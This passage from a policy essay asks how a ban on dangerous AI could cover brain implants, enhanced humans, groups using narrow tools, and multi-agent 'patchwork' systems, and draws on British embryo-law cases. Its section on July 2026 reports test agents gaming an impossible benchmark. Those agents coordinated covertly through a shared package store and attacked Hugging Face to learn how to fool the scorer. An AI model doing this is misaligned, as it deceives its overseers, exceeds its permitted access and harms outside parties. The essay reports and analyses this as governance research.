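The decoder is also a trained network, so it probably counts as AI, but it is far too small to be monitored. Training a decoder with ten million parameters on ten hours of recordings, at 50 readings a second and with a hundred passes through the data, would take about 10¹⁶ FLOP, a millionth of the monitoring limit. Lena's brain would be learning too. Tesla Mag describes users who begin by trying to move a hand and within minutes think only of where the cursor should go. An inspector would be unlikely to call that a training run, although the electronics give her neurons feedback much as they do for neurons cultured in a dish.

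The last device does not exist. It would read what Lena was working on, have a model generate the next step, and stimulate her brain so that the step came to her as an idea. The software would be AI under both legal definitions, but the danger might come from the software and Lena together. Tested alone, the software might produce only fragments that make no sense without Lena's expertise, and Lena might be an ordinary biologist when the device is off. An inspector could test them together, but the result would be a judgement about a person, and the inspector could infer little from it about the next person to wear the same type of device. After some years, Lena might also have learned so much from the device's suggestions that switching it off would make little difference.

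No sharp line separates the last two devices. The language model in a speech decoder already chooses between likely words, and Neuralink's prototype keyboard suggests corrections. Engineers could extend these suggestions from a word to a sentence, and then to a plan. A rule that allowed decoding but forbade proposing would have the same problem as de Blanc's ban on one middle square.

The EU Act addresses part of this. It prohibits AI that uses subliminal techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm, and its preamble mentions machine-brain interfaces. That rule would protect Lena from her implant, but it does much less to protect other people from what she does with it.

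### Enhancement as a way out of a halt

Some people who want to halt AI also want to enhance human intelligence so that the halt can eventually end. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, has argued for using the time to make some people intelligent enough to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. tsvibt, who questioned whether a ban needs a precise definition, has also surveyed ways to make people much more intelligent. Supporters hope that enhanced researchers would notice errors that present researchers miss, including errors in their own plans.

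Ordinary embryo selection would hardly help. Suppose the parents of 1% of the world's newborns each chose from ten embryos, and this raised the children's average IQ by seven points. If IQ followed an exact bell curve, about 270 of those 1.3 million children would have an IQ above 160, instead of about 40. That would add some 225 such people a year to the 4,100 or so already born. Iterated selection might do far more, but scientists would have to make it work and run it for several years, and the children would need another 20 or 25 years to grow up. That is too slow to matter while companies race to build AI, though it might be fast enough if a halt lasted for decades.

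People who understand superintelligence well enough to make it safe could probably also build an unsafe one, perhaps with less computation than inspectors look for. An enforcer that bans whatever could cause extinction might therefore restrict the people most likely to make the ban unnecessary. Goertzel's Nanny has a similar problem, because its mandate could extend to preventing people from being enhanced enough to outwit it. The draft agreement would leave enhanced people alone as long as they did not rely on restricted computers or research. They could then still make the ban unnecessary, but the agreement offers no protection if they turn out to be dangerous.

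Intelligence doesn't make people kind or careful. An enhanced researcher might want power, or might believe that the halt was a mistake. Supporters can reply that a person grows up among other people, lives at human speed and cannot be copied, so others have years to judge her character. That does make even a very intelligent person easier to live with than a superintelligent machine. The reply is weaker for a generation with abilities far outside human experience, since nobody has practice judging such people.

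Others object that embryo selection could create an unfair elite. City News Service puts the cost of a full cycle of sequencing, scoring and selection at $50,000 to $200,000, and the customers are mostly rich. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* warns of a society of genetic haves and have-nots, like the one in the film *Gattaca*. The gains available now are too small to create one, but *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* predicts that if today's IVF patients alone could choose from hundreds of embryos, their children would dominate the next generation's elite. The objection would be stronger under a halt, because a small group of enhanced people, born mostly to wealthy parents, might decide what goals a superintelligence should have.

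The drafters of a ban would need to decide whether they feared only machines or any mind far more capable than an ordinary human's. If they never considered the question, the ban would have what Hart called indeterminacy of aim, and the enforcer would not know whether to protect enhanced researchers or stop them.

### Why "artificial" does not settle it

Banning only *artificial* intelligence may not clearly exclude enhanced people, because their origins can be artificial to different degrees. A child selected as an embryo has a natural genome, produced by the usual random mixing of her parents' genes. She could have been born without any test, and only the choice of embryo was artificial. If the embryo were also edited, a few letters of her DNA would be artificial too. After ten generations of selection in a dish, a child would have no parents in the usual sense, though every variant in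 her genome might still come from some ordinary donor. If a laboratory synthesised the whole genome, she would still be a human baby, but the genome's makers would have designed her about as deliberately as programmers design software.

A person with an implant is an ordinary human being with a manufactured part. A pacemaker doesn't make its wearer artificial, and few people would say that a speech implant does. If somebody replaced a brain with electronics a little at a time, the word "artificial" wouldn't help anyone decide when to stop calling the result a person.

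An enforcer could check for selection only through clinic records, because examining a child could not show whether her traits came from selection or chance. It could license fertility clinics, as British law already does for other reasons, and ban certain procedures. These controls would work only before birth. After that, the enforcer could act only against the child, who would have broken no rule. Locking her up, monitoring her for life or forbidding her to study mathematics would punish her for her parents' decision.

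An enforcer might control implants more easily, by ordering the manufacturer to switch them off, but the man who phoned his wife would then lose his voice again, and removing the device would take brain surgery. Inspection would also be intrusive, because an inspector might have to examine recordings of the wearer's brain to learn whether an implant was proposing thoughts or only decoding them. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. In 2023, its supreme court ordered a company to delete data that a consumer headset had collected from a former senator.

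For now, an enforcer could mostly leave implants alone. Brain tissue tolerates very little heat, so an implant cannot hold anything like an H100 chip. Any powerful model has to run elsewhere, on hardware that inspectors can already look for. The enforcer could restrict that model without taking away the decoder that lets the wearer speak. This would work only until engineers could fit a capable model into a device that runs as cool as the brain.

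## Groups of people with narrow tools and no single AI

Somebody with an implant is one person joined to one tool, so an inspector knows whom to examine. But a group can also have a dangerous ability that none of its members has alone. Forty chemists, programmers and engineers who share a few dozen narrow tools, each limited to one kind of task, might together be able to do something terrible. An inspector who examined each person and tool separately would find only ordinary people and legal software.

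Companies, armies and laboratories have always done things that no single member could do, and proposals to ban dangerous AI mostly don't cover them. This exemption will become harder to justify as narrow tools take over more of their members' mental work.

### Firms and states as minds

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed such groups in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he defined a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects that vastly outperforms any current cognitive system across many very general fields. He distinguished it from a speed superintelligence, which does what a human mind does but much faster, and from a quality superintelligence, which thinks better than any human. *Superintelligence 5*, an online summary of Bostrom's chapter, adds that a collective is especially good at tasks that its members can divide and work on at the same time.

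Some people think that superhuman minds of this kind already exist. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* counts an organisation's computers as part of the organisation. It argues that the whole is intelligent because economists can describe it as having preferences and it is very good at satisfying them. Luke Muehlhauser objected that organisations are less versatile than people. For example, a firm that builds excellent aircraft is usually not good at writing novels.

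AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* accepts the comparison between corporations and superintelligence only in a limited sense. Corporations come closest to collective superintelligence, but Bostrom reserved that term for systems far more powerful than any human group so far. Hiring more people also doesn't make anyone think faster or better. A company can pay ten thousand people to read ten thousand reports in a day, but it can't get anyone to read a report in a second or have an idea that no human could have.

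This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that superintelligence would be nothing new. It is less reassuring to an enforcer, because a group can be dangerous without superhuman thoughts if its task can be split into parts that individual people can do. Narrow tools also weaken the reply. A chess program plays faster and better than any person, so a club that owns one gains both speed and quality, though only at chess. A group with enough tools could make the same gain in every field its task involves.

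Bostrom's definition would also go out of date, because it compares a system with "current" ones. An enforcer applying it in 2150 would have to decide whether "current" means 2014 or 2150. If it means 2014, ordinary companies might all be forbidden by then. If it means 2150, the ban would apply only to a group far ahead of its contemporaries, so every group on Earth could become dangerous without breaking it if they all advanced at the same pace.

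### What experiments on groups have found

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. They had a day to debate each move on a forum and vote on it. A few strong young players gave advice, and many participants used chess programs. Kasparov won after 62 moves, but said he had never put so much effort into a game. In the Polymath project of 2009, the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited readers of his blog to look for a new proof of a theorem in combinatorics, and a few dozen people found one within weeks.

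Both groups had some exceptional members, and both worked on a single problem. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) asked whether groups, like individuals, have a general ability. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a single statistical factor usually accounts for 30 to 50% of the variation in scores. The researchers looked for a similar factor in groups, using 699 people.

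In the first of two studies, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours solving visual puzzles, brainstorming, making joint moral judgements and negotiating over limited resources. One factor accounted for 43% of the variation in the groups' scores, and the next largest for 18%. In the second study, of 152 groups of two to five people, the figures were 44% and 20%. In the first study, a group's score on the main factor predicted how well it played draughts against a computer (a correlation of 0.52). The average intelligence of its members did not predict this significantly (0.18). Groups tended to score higher on the factor if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and if nobody dominated the conversation.

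Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, re-examined six published samples and found that the factor explained little of the variation on many tasks. They also suspected that some groups had hardly tried. Groups that don't try do badly at everything, which makes scores on different tasks correlate for reasons unrelated to intelligence. The data also came in clusters, which can produce the same correlation. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*.

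Two reviews from 2021 reached opposite conclusions. Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), who included Woolley, pooled 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* and found strong support for a general factor. The best predictor of this factor was how members worked together, ahead of their individual skill. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, found that every attempt to reproduce the factor by researchers unconnected with Woolley had partly or completely failed, while every attempt by her and her associates had succeeded. An experienced team may run these tests better, but the pattern is a reason for caution. *High-performing teams* found no significant link between collective intelligence and the causes Woolley had proposed, such as taking turns in conversation. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective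 Intelligence*, used the same 22 studies to divide the general factor into collective memory, attention and reasoning.

Neither the factor nor the members' average IQ would help an enforcer much. Rowe and colleagues put the correlation between the factor and performance on further tasks at 0.26, and cite earlier reviews that found 0.28 for average IQ. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the differences between groups that each measure accounts for, which is only 7 or 8%. The groups were also tiny, and most worked together for a few hours, so an inspector couldn't use either measure to predict what a company of five thousand could do in ten years.

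### What people had to add to a drug-discovery model

King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes a warning from people who use AI to discover medicines. They tested on a computer what would happen if somebody deliberately used such a model to cause harm. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* reports that the model proposed a large number of toxic molecules within hours, including known chemical weapons. Nobody made or tested any of the molecules, so the result shows how easily people can redirect a narrow model, but not how poisonous its new suggestions would be.

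The danger comes almost entirely from the people who might use the model, which had no general ability and no aims. People had to think of the harmful use, redirect the model and judge whether its answers made sense. They also decided to stop, which the model could not have done. A group that wanted a weapon would have needed much more, including laboratory skills, materials and willing members. Under the draft agreement, the model is a small, legal AI for medical research.

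Other narrow tools could gradually take over some of what people contribute. Each would be as limited as the drug-discovery model, and an inspector who tested each one separately would have no reason to object.

### AI services

The engineer Eric Drexler argues that very advanced AI is likely to arrive this way, in a model he calls comprehensive AI services. A service is a piece of AI with a bounded task, such as translating a document or checking a circuit design. When no existing service can do what people need, other services help develop a new one. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports his view that as AI tools do more and more of AI development, the whole process could become superhumanly intelligent without containing any agent, a system that makes plans to achieve a goal of its own.

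Drexler's picture gives some grounds for hope, because a process with no long-term plans has no motive to deceive its makers or resist being switched off. The same review gives two reasons for doubt. Bostrom and the writer Gwern expect companies to give their tools more general abilities, because a tool that can take on more tasks is worth more. A system of specialised tools might also start to behave like an agent, even if none of its parts does.

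Suppose one service looks for profitable products, another designs them, another orders the parts, and a fourth adjusts the other three whenever profits fall. The whole system persistently pursues profit and works around obstacles, even though nobody built a planner. An enforcer that searched each service for long-term goals would find none.

### General ability from limited agents

In a related argument, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues suggest in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that artificial general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork", a network of AI agents that each lack general ability but have complementary skills. In their example, one agent divides up the work of producing a financial report, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth runs code to analyse the trends. The first agent then writes the report, which none of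 them could have produced alone.

Money is the main reason to expect such networks. The best general model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper specialized ones and need ways to combine them. Shared communication standards let agents find and hire one another. Tomašev and colleagues think that a general ability could build up gradually as skills accumulate, or appear suddenly when somebody introduces a better program for assigning work. It might not need a central coordinator. *Position* (2026) goes further and presents systems of agents, rather than the enlargement of a single model, as the foreseeable path to general intelligence.

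It is less clear that the patchwork would come first. Tomašev and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that most models could not complete software tasks that would take a person more than three hours. Single agents have since become much more capable, which leaves fewer gaps for other agents to fill. A ban on training larger models could reverse this, because combining small ones would then be the obvious way to make progress.

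Tomašev and colleagues admit that including people in a patchwork makes the claim of general intelligence almost trivial, since a group that includes people can obviously do what people do. They therefore ask who sets the objectives. If the network decides what to do and hires human experts only for narrow jobs, it still counts as a patchwork AGI "in a weaker sense". The experts might not know what their work was for. From the outside, such a network could look much like a company whose staff use a lot of software, though the network would be giving the orders.

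Tomašev and colleagues would recognise a patchwork by looking for networks that routinely solve problems no single agent can, across enough different fields. They would also map which agents deal with one another and watch for tight, lasting clusters. They expect agents to stay just below any fixed threshold, so they want some triggers to be secret and to change. That may work for a market with a regulator, but it fits badly with a ban, which people have to be able to follow.

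### Twelve hundred agents in July 2026

In July 2026, agents that were supposed to work alone formed a large group without anyone's permission. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems, and had launched tens of thousands of agents. Some of the problems were impossible. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, agents looking for a way to cheat noticed one another's traces in a shared store of software packages and began using it as a message board. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

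The group did things that METR thinks even a single long-running agent probably could not have done. Some agents took risks that were likely to ruin their own attempt at the test, because the result would help the others. A lone agent would have had no reason to do this, with nobody to pass the result to. One agent became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, but these were only about a tenth of all assignments made while it was active.

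Every part of this group was an AI, and all the agents ran for one company that kept records of them. It is still hard to say where the system began and ended:

| Where an enforcer might draw the boundary | Size | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The trained models | Several, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model | Treats a copy that did nothing like one that led the attack |
| All the agents in the test | Tens of thousands | Most never used the board |
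| Agents on the main board | About 1,200 | Includes about 500 that did not join the attack, and omits agents that used only other boards |
| Agents that attacked Hugging Face | About 700 | Omits agents that helped only with the earlier research |

The membership also kept changing. New agents arrived in batches, and many stopped at the same time early on July 12 for reasons METR could not establish. Some had set traps that sent information back to the board after the agents had stopped running. An enforcer that shut down all 700 attackers would have left their discoveries on the board for the next agents to arrive. If it had closed the main board, agents could have moved to another.

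OpenAI took about a week to notice that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that on July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, it found evidence that its own agents were responsible. An enforcer would probably take longer to find a similar group spread across twenty companies in ten countries.

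### Why limits on the parts do not limit the whole

The draft agreement would easily have covered the July agents, because each agent was a computational system and so was the group. OpenAI had presumably trained its leading models with far more than 10²⁴ FLOP, so the draft would have forbidden those models before any agent could send a message. The EU's definition covers the agents just as easily.

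Each narrow tool that the forty people use is probably AI under both legal definitions, but the people are neither machines nor, presumably, computational systems. A lawyer could argue that the people and the tools together form one large computational system, but by that reasoning every firm with a payroll program would be one too. If the group is not an AI, the draft doesn't count it as a superintelligence either, no matter how much it could destroy.

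The training limits don't help, because each applies to a single run. Suppose the group trains a hundred different tools with just under 10²² FLOP each. It wouldn't have to report any of them, although together they take almost 10²⁴ FLOP, the legal maximum for a single run. An unmonitored cluster of sixteen H100s could train all hundred in two years. The group could also run thousands of copies of each tool without adding to the training compute counted.

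Adding up the compute behind all the tools a group uses would not tell an enforcer what the group can do with them. A large university might exceed any sensible limit with thousands of small models for weather, grammar and medical scans, while a dangerous group might need only five.

Testing the tools together would reveal more but take much longer. Twenty tools can form 190 pairs and more than a million larger combinations. As with Lena's implant, the inspector would also have to test the tools with the people who use them.

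A ban on anything that could cause a stated catastrophe avoids all this, because it applies to the group directly, whatever the group is made of. But it also applies to groups that nobody meant to ban. If the catastrophe is a billion deaths, the first candidates are the armed forces of the larger nuclear powers. A laboratory that stores dangerous viruses might also qualify, as might a company whose products run in every power station. An enforcer that took the wording literally would have to disarm Russia and the United States, and no government would sign a treaty that appointed a machine to do that.

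The drafters could exempt states, but a state could then shelter the group they were worried about. They could limit the ban to new abilities, but then the enforcer would have to judge whether an army with better software has a new ability or an old one. They would also need to exempt the enforcer, because anything strong enough to stop every dangerous project in the world for 200 years could probably cause a catastrophe itself.

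### Adding one tool at a time

A hypothetical group of seven engineers looks for flaws in the software that controls water pumps and reports them to the manufacturers. The group couldn't come close to causing human extinction, so this example assumes that the ban names a smaller catastrophe, a whole country without running water for a month. The engineers add one tool a year and train each with 5×10²¹ FLOP, half the reporting threshold.

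| Year | New tool | What the engineers still do | Total training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches records of known flaws | Nearly everything | 5×10²¹ FLOP |
| 2 | Marks suspicious code | Check every suspicion | 10²² |
| 3 | Demonstrates that a flaw is real | Choose what to examine and carry results from tool to tool | 1.5×10²² |
| 4 | Lists the water companies that use the faulty software | The same | 2×10²² |
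| 5 | Passes work between the other tools | Set the aims and approve the reports | 2.5×10²² |
| 6 | Sets the aims and hires people | The narrow jobs it gives them | 3×10²² |

In the third year, the group gets a tool that could do damage in the wrong hands. The group has a good reason to want it, because manufacturers often ignore warnings that come without proof. If an enforcer forbade the tool, the pumps would be less safe from anyone who found the same flaws and didn't report them.

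A ban by outcome would take effect in the fourth year, when the group knows which flaws are real and where they are, and could for the first time cut off a country's water. The tool that completes this ability is little more than an address book. If the engineers had bought it first, a different tool would have triggered the ban. Suppose the catastrophe requires only the tools from years two, three and four. If the engineers acquire their tools in a random order, each of those three is equally likely to come last among them and look like the dangerous one. The danger comes from the combination, so no list of forbidden tools would describe it correctly.

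The draft agreement's definition of AI would point instead to the fifth year, when a program starts passing work between the tools. Until then the tools are separate programs that people use, but with that program they arguably form one computational system. If an inspector removed it, the engineers would go back to copying files by hand, which would be slower, but they could still turn off the water.

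Under Tomašev and colleagues' test, the important change would come in the sixth year, when the software starts to set the objectives and the engineers become its contractors. That is a sensible point to start worrying about losing control of a machine, but it is too late to start worrying about the engineers, who by then have had the ability to cause the catastrophe for two years.

The choice between these years depends on what the drafters feared. If they feared only machines that act on their own, the enforcer should leave the group alone until the fifth or sixth year. If they feared any group that could cut off a country's water, they needed a rule that covered people as well as machines, such as licensing the engineers or requiring two separate organisations to approve each use of the tools.

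Whatever the drafters chose, the engineers could make the enforcer's job harder by splitting into separate companies. One company could keep the tools that find and demonstrate flaws, and sell the results. Another could keep the list of water companies. Neither could cut off the water alone, and an inspector could search both offices without finding anything the ban covered. If one company bought the other's files, it would regain that ability, so the enforcer would have to watch for such sales.

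## British embryo law and the embryo made without fertilisation

No court has yet had to decide whether a ban on AI covers a dish of neurons or a firm full of narrow tools, but British judges have faced a very similar question about embryos. In 1990 Parliament defined an embryo by fertilisation, the usual way of making one. Seven years later, scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep from an embryo made without fertilisation. Updating the law took two appeals, an emergency Act and eventually a new definition, which a newer invention has since put in doubt.

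### A definition with fertilisation in it

In 1982, four years after the first IVF baby was born, the British government set up a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend rules for fertility treatment and embryo research. Jackson (2024) recounts in *Regulating embryo models in the UK* that the committee's members disagreed about when a person's life begins, so they asked instead how people should treat embryos. They concluded that there had to be some limits, and that an embryo should have a "special status", though a lower one than a child's.

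The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* put this approach into law. Anyone who creates an embryo in a laboratory, or does research on one, needs a licence from the regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). Nobody may grow an embryo for more than 14 days, or past the appearance of the primitive streak, a band of cells that forms at the point when the embryo can no longer split into twins. A scientist who breaks this limit risks ten years in prison.

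The Act originally defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete", and added that fertilisation is not complete until a two-cell zygote appears. Its purpose was to control what people do with early human life, and it used the category of embryo to do this. A reader could take fertilisation either as part of what an embryo is or as a sign of when an embryo begins to count, but in 1990 hardly anyone had a reason to ask which was meant.

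### The sheep and the lawsuit

*Using a moot to develop students' understanding of human cloning* (Pattinson and Kind, 2017) describes how Dolly the sheep was made. Her makers removed the nucleus from an egg, used an electric shock to fuse the egg with a cell from another sheep's udder, and started development with chemical signals. The method, which lawyers call cell nuclear replacement, worked once in 277 attempts. It uses no sperm, so a human embryo made this way would never reach the point "where fertilisation is complete".

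The government's lawyers advised in 1997 that courts would look to the purpose of the Act and find that it covered embryos made without fertilisation. The Pro-Life Alliance, which opposed both cloning and embryo research, went to court to establish that it did not. The group hoped that Parliament would then have to respond and would ban cloning completely.

On 15 November 2001, in *Regina (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health*, Mr Justice Crane ruled for the Alliance. He accepted that the product of cell nuclear replacement is naturally called an embryo once it has two cells, but held that the Act regulated only embryos that had completed fertilisation, which this kind never undergoes. The ruling left human cloning unregulated in Britain. The Independent's *Cloning of babies can go ahead, court rules* quotes Bruno Quintavalle, the Alliance director who brought the case, as saying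 that no public authority could stop a cloner.

### A new crime in fourteen days

The government appealed, but ministers did not want to wait for the result because an Italian doctor wanted to clone a baby. According to Hansard (2001), the official record of Parliament, the House of Lords debated an emergency bill 11 days after the judgment, and the bill completed its passage three days later, on 29 November. The new law made it a crime, with up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman a human embryo "created otherwise than by fertilisation".

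The health minister Lord Hunt said the bill avoided the word "cloning" because such terms mean different things to different people while the science is changing. The 1990 Act covered embryos made by fertilisation, and the new bill covered those made by any other method, so whatever methods were invented later, only something that was not an embryo could fall outside both.

The bill was rushed, and this left gaps. Baroness Knight complained that peers could not amend it, and listed things it would still allow, such as putting cloned human embryos into animals or artificial wombs. It also did not cover research, so until the appeal succeeded, anyone could clone a human embryo for an experiment without a licence.

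### How the higher courts closed the gap

The Court of Appeal unanimously reversed the ruling on 18 January 2002, as Hansard (2002) records. Dyer, in *UK judges reverse decision on cloned embryos*, reports that the judges thought they could "strain" the language of the Act to achieve its purpose. In effect, they added words, so that an embryo had to complete fertilisation only if fertilisation had produced it. Lord Phillips said that Parliament would certainly have included cloning if it had known of the technique, according to PET's *Cloned embryos are covered by UK law*. (PET, the Progress Educational Trust, is a charity that publishes news and comment on fertility and genetics.)

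That remark comes close to filling a gap in the law, and British judges may interpret a law but not fill gaps in it. In PET's *Interpreting the House of Lords decision on cloning*, written just after the final appeal, Jackson explains that a judge who asks what Parliament would have wanted, had it foreseen the new technique, is guessing at legislation that Parliament never passed.

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, therefore reached the same result by different reasoning in *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle* (2003). It used a test that Lord Wilberforce had set out in a 1981 case about nurses and a new method of abortion. Under this test, a court may apply an old law to new facts if they belong to the same genus, or kind, as the facts Parliament was dealing with, or if the law has a clear purpose that can only be fulfilled by extending it. The test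 alone does not determine the outcome of a case. Lord Wilberforce used it in 1981 to argue that the nurses were acting unlawfully, but he was in the minority.

Lord Bingham illustrated the limits by saying that a law about dogs can never apply to cats, but can apply to an animal that nobody regarded as a dog when the law was passed and everybody does now. A cloned embryo was like the second animal. As an organism, it closely resembled an embryo made by fertilisation, and the main difference, that it could grow into a copy of a living person, was a reason for more control. Lord Steyn reasoned that including cloned embryos also fitted the law's purpose, because Parliament had wanted comprehensive protection for embryos, however they were made.

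On this reading, the words about fertilisation only set the point at which an embryo begins to count, so they don't exclude embryos made without it. The High Court had mistakenly treated fertilisation, which was only a proxy, as part of what makes something an embryo.

Lord Bingham also cited a judge who had held in the 1970s that a tape recording was a "document", because one of a document's main functions is to provide information. Someone who reasoned about AI this way would ask what a thing does rather than what it is made of. This is a good way to catch missed cases, such as a culture of neurons that did the work of a dangerous AI, which would fall under the ban however its makers described it. But it can also lead to wrongful bans, and might cover an emulated woman who only did an office job.

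### The clause that stayed literal

The 1990 Act did ban one kind of cloning, by forbidding anyone to replace the nucleus of a cell of an embryo. Dolly's makers replaced the nucleus of an egg, which is not an embryo, so the Lords held that the ban did not apply to their method. The Lords had brought cloning under the Act by reading its definition of an embryo according to its purpose, but they read the ban literally, which kept cloning legal. Scientists could clone human embryos for research if the HFEA gave them a licence.

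Bruno Quintavalle attacked this outcome in PET's *Shoddy judgement from Law Lords*. Lord Bingham had said that Parliament did not know embryos could exist without fertilisation. Quintavalle answered that the Warnock report and the debates before the Act had discussed this possibility, and that Parliament had intended to ban cloning. He has a point about Parliament's intention, since legislators who made one form of nuclear replacement a crime probably had concerns about the others too. But this does not help the argument that won his case in the High Court, because a Parliament that disliked cloning would hardly have wanted to leave it unregulated.

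Pattinson and Kind suggest a better reason to treat replacing an embryo's nucleus differently from replacing an egg's nucleus, which is that only the first method destroys an embryo. Even so, the purpose the judges found made it clear enough that the Act covered cloned embryos, but much less clear whether the Act should permit them.

The ruling also left gaps elsewhere in the Act. The 14-day limit runs from when sperm and egg are mixed, so for a cloned embryo it would never start. The consent rules protect people who provide sperm or eggs, so someone's skin cell could be used to clone them without their consent. The HFEA had to deal with both gaps through licence conditions. Pattinson and Kind would have preferred the judges to read "fertilisation" and "gamete" (a sperm or egg) broadly throughout the Act. They add that most academic commentators thought the Act did not cover cloned embryos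 at all.

### The definition of 2008

Parliament took much longer to change the definition permanently. The government promised a review in January 2004, and Pincock reports in *UK consults on embryo law* that it later asked the public about the definition of an embryo, among other things. Parliament passed the amendments in 2008, but the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* still contained the old wording in September 2009, almost eight years after the High Court's ruling.

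The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* now defines an embryo as "a live human embryo". The term includes an egg that is being fertilised or "undergoing any other process capable of resulting in an embryo". A separate section covers embryos that mix human and animal material. Ministers can add to the definition by regulation, without a new Act.

Lawmakers were able to write this sort of catch-all before the cloning of Dolly the sheep became public. *Variations and voids*, a survey of cloning laws, describes a Spanish law from before then that forbade cloning people by any "procedure capable of originating several identical human beings". That wording covered cell nuclear replacement without naming it.

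The new British definition no longer depends on how the embryo was made, but it is circular. It limits the Act to live human embryos and leaves the meaning of "embryo" to ordinary speech. This works for cloning because both sides in the lawsuit agreed that a cloned embryo was an embryo.

### Embryo models

They would disagree about embryo models. Scientists can get stem cells to organise themselves into a structure that resembles an early embryo, without an egg or sperm. In 2023 two groups, one led by Magdalena Zernicka-Goetz of Cambridge and Caltech and the other based in Israel, reported the most advanced human models yet. Wiener Zeitung's *Embryonen künstlich hergestellt* compares them to embryos of about 13 or 14 days. The models had no heartbeat or beginnings of a brain, but they contained cells of the types that normally form the placenta, the yolk sac and the embryo itself. Mouse models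 have developed further, forming a structure like a beating heart.

Nobody knows whether a human embryo model could become a baby. When researchers transferred monkey embryo models into monkeys, the pregnancies ended within days, according to The Swaddle's *The First Synthetic Human Embryos Are Here*. Transferring a human model into a woman to find out would be grossly unethical. So testing safely whether the process is "capable of resulting in an embryo" is as hard as testing safely whether an AI could destroy humanity.

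Zernicka-Goetz says the models are not embryos, and the HFEA assumes the same. Jackson thinks judges would strain the Act by extending it to the models, because there is doubt about whether they are embryos, and in 2003 there was no such doubt about cloned embryos. Yet a model could eventually pass what some scientists call a Turing test, meaning that an expert who did not know its origin could not tell it from an embryo. The Act's purpose does not settle the matter either. Warnock's committee won agreement by declining to say what gives an embryo its special status, so its report gives no basis for deciding whether a model has the same status, a problem Hart would have called indeterminacy of aim.

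If models are not embryos, the Act has another gap. It forbids placing in a woman "an embryo" other than one made from ordinary eggs and sperm. On Jackson's reading, a doctor could therefore lawfully implant a model, though doing so would seriously breach professional duty. pharmaphorum's *UK gets guidance on synthetic human embryos for research* reports that the HFEA's chief executive believes the law already forbids implanting models. The 2001 bill had the same gap, since it too applied only to embryos.

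Ministers could use their power to add embryo models to the definition, but they never have. The power is not much use, because it would subject models to every rule for embryos. Those rules include a list of permitted research purposes that leaves out one of the models' most promising uses, testing whether medicines harm a developing baby. The 14-day limit would also make little sense, because a model has no day of fertilisation to count from and can skip the primitive streak. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British advisory body, says that a similar legal interpretation has effectively halted research on models in Australia.

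For now, British scientists follow a voluntary code that PET and the university network Cambridge Reproduction published in 2024. PET's *First dedicated guidance for embryo model research published by experts* says the code sets time limits case by case, rather than one fixed limit, because different models grow at different rates. The International Society for Stem Cell Research had divided models into "integrated" ones, which contain all the parts needed for further development, and simpler ones that needed less oversight. Jackson warned in 2024 that this distinction would be hard to enforce. In 2025 the society dropped it, asked for oversight of all three-dimensional models, and ruled out growing any model to the point where it might survive as a baby.

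Legislators have moved more slowly. In July 2025 a British minister told Parliament that the government had not formally assessed how to regulate the models (Parallel Parliament, *Human Embryo Experiments*, 2025). In June 2026 the Nuffield Council was still asking for the Act to be changed to state that models and embryos are legally distinct, ban implanting a model, and create a "sandbox" in which the regulator could try out lighter rules. France may reach the question sooner. *Embryo research and stem cells in France* (Willows, 2026) considers what the next revision of French bioethics law could mean for embryo models.

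### What an enforcer would lack

The 2001 to 2003 repair worked because the judges could find out what Parliament had intended. They had Warnock's report and records of the debates, all less than twenty years old, and Warnock herself was a member of the House of Lords. An enforcer that outlived its drafters would depend on their documents, so it would help if they wrote down their reasons, as Scher and colleagues did for the draft agreement. But embryo models show that even well-recorded reasons can fail to settle a new case, particularly where the drafters reached agreement by leaving a hard question open.

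A losing party could also appeal. Three courts read the same sentence, and one held that it excluded cloned embryos, another that it included them if some words were added, and the third that it included them as written. A single enforcer would have adopted one of these views, perhaps the first, and a thousand copies of it would probably have agreed. Goertzel's Nanny would hear objections, but it would decide for itself whether they were right.

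The Pro-Life Alliance also had to bring a case to expose the gap in the law, which the government had every reason to ignore. The worst the group suffered was a bill for legal costs. Under an AI enforcer with worldwide surveillance, a person who argued that some new kind of mind was legal might come under suspicion instead of getting a hearing.

Parliament could change the law in a fortnight, but an AI enforcer might have no legislature above it or, like Goertzel's Nanny, might resist any change to its goals. Two weeks without a law on cloning did no harm, because the technique hardly worked and a pregnancy takes nine months, whereas a dangerous AI could be copied all over the world in that time.

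### Who gains from a broad reading

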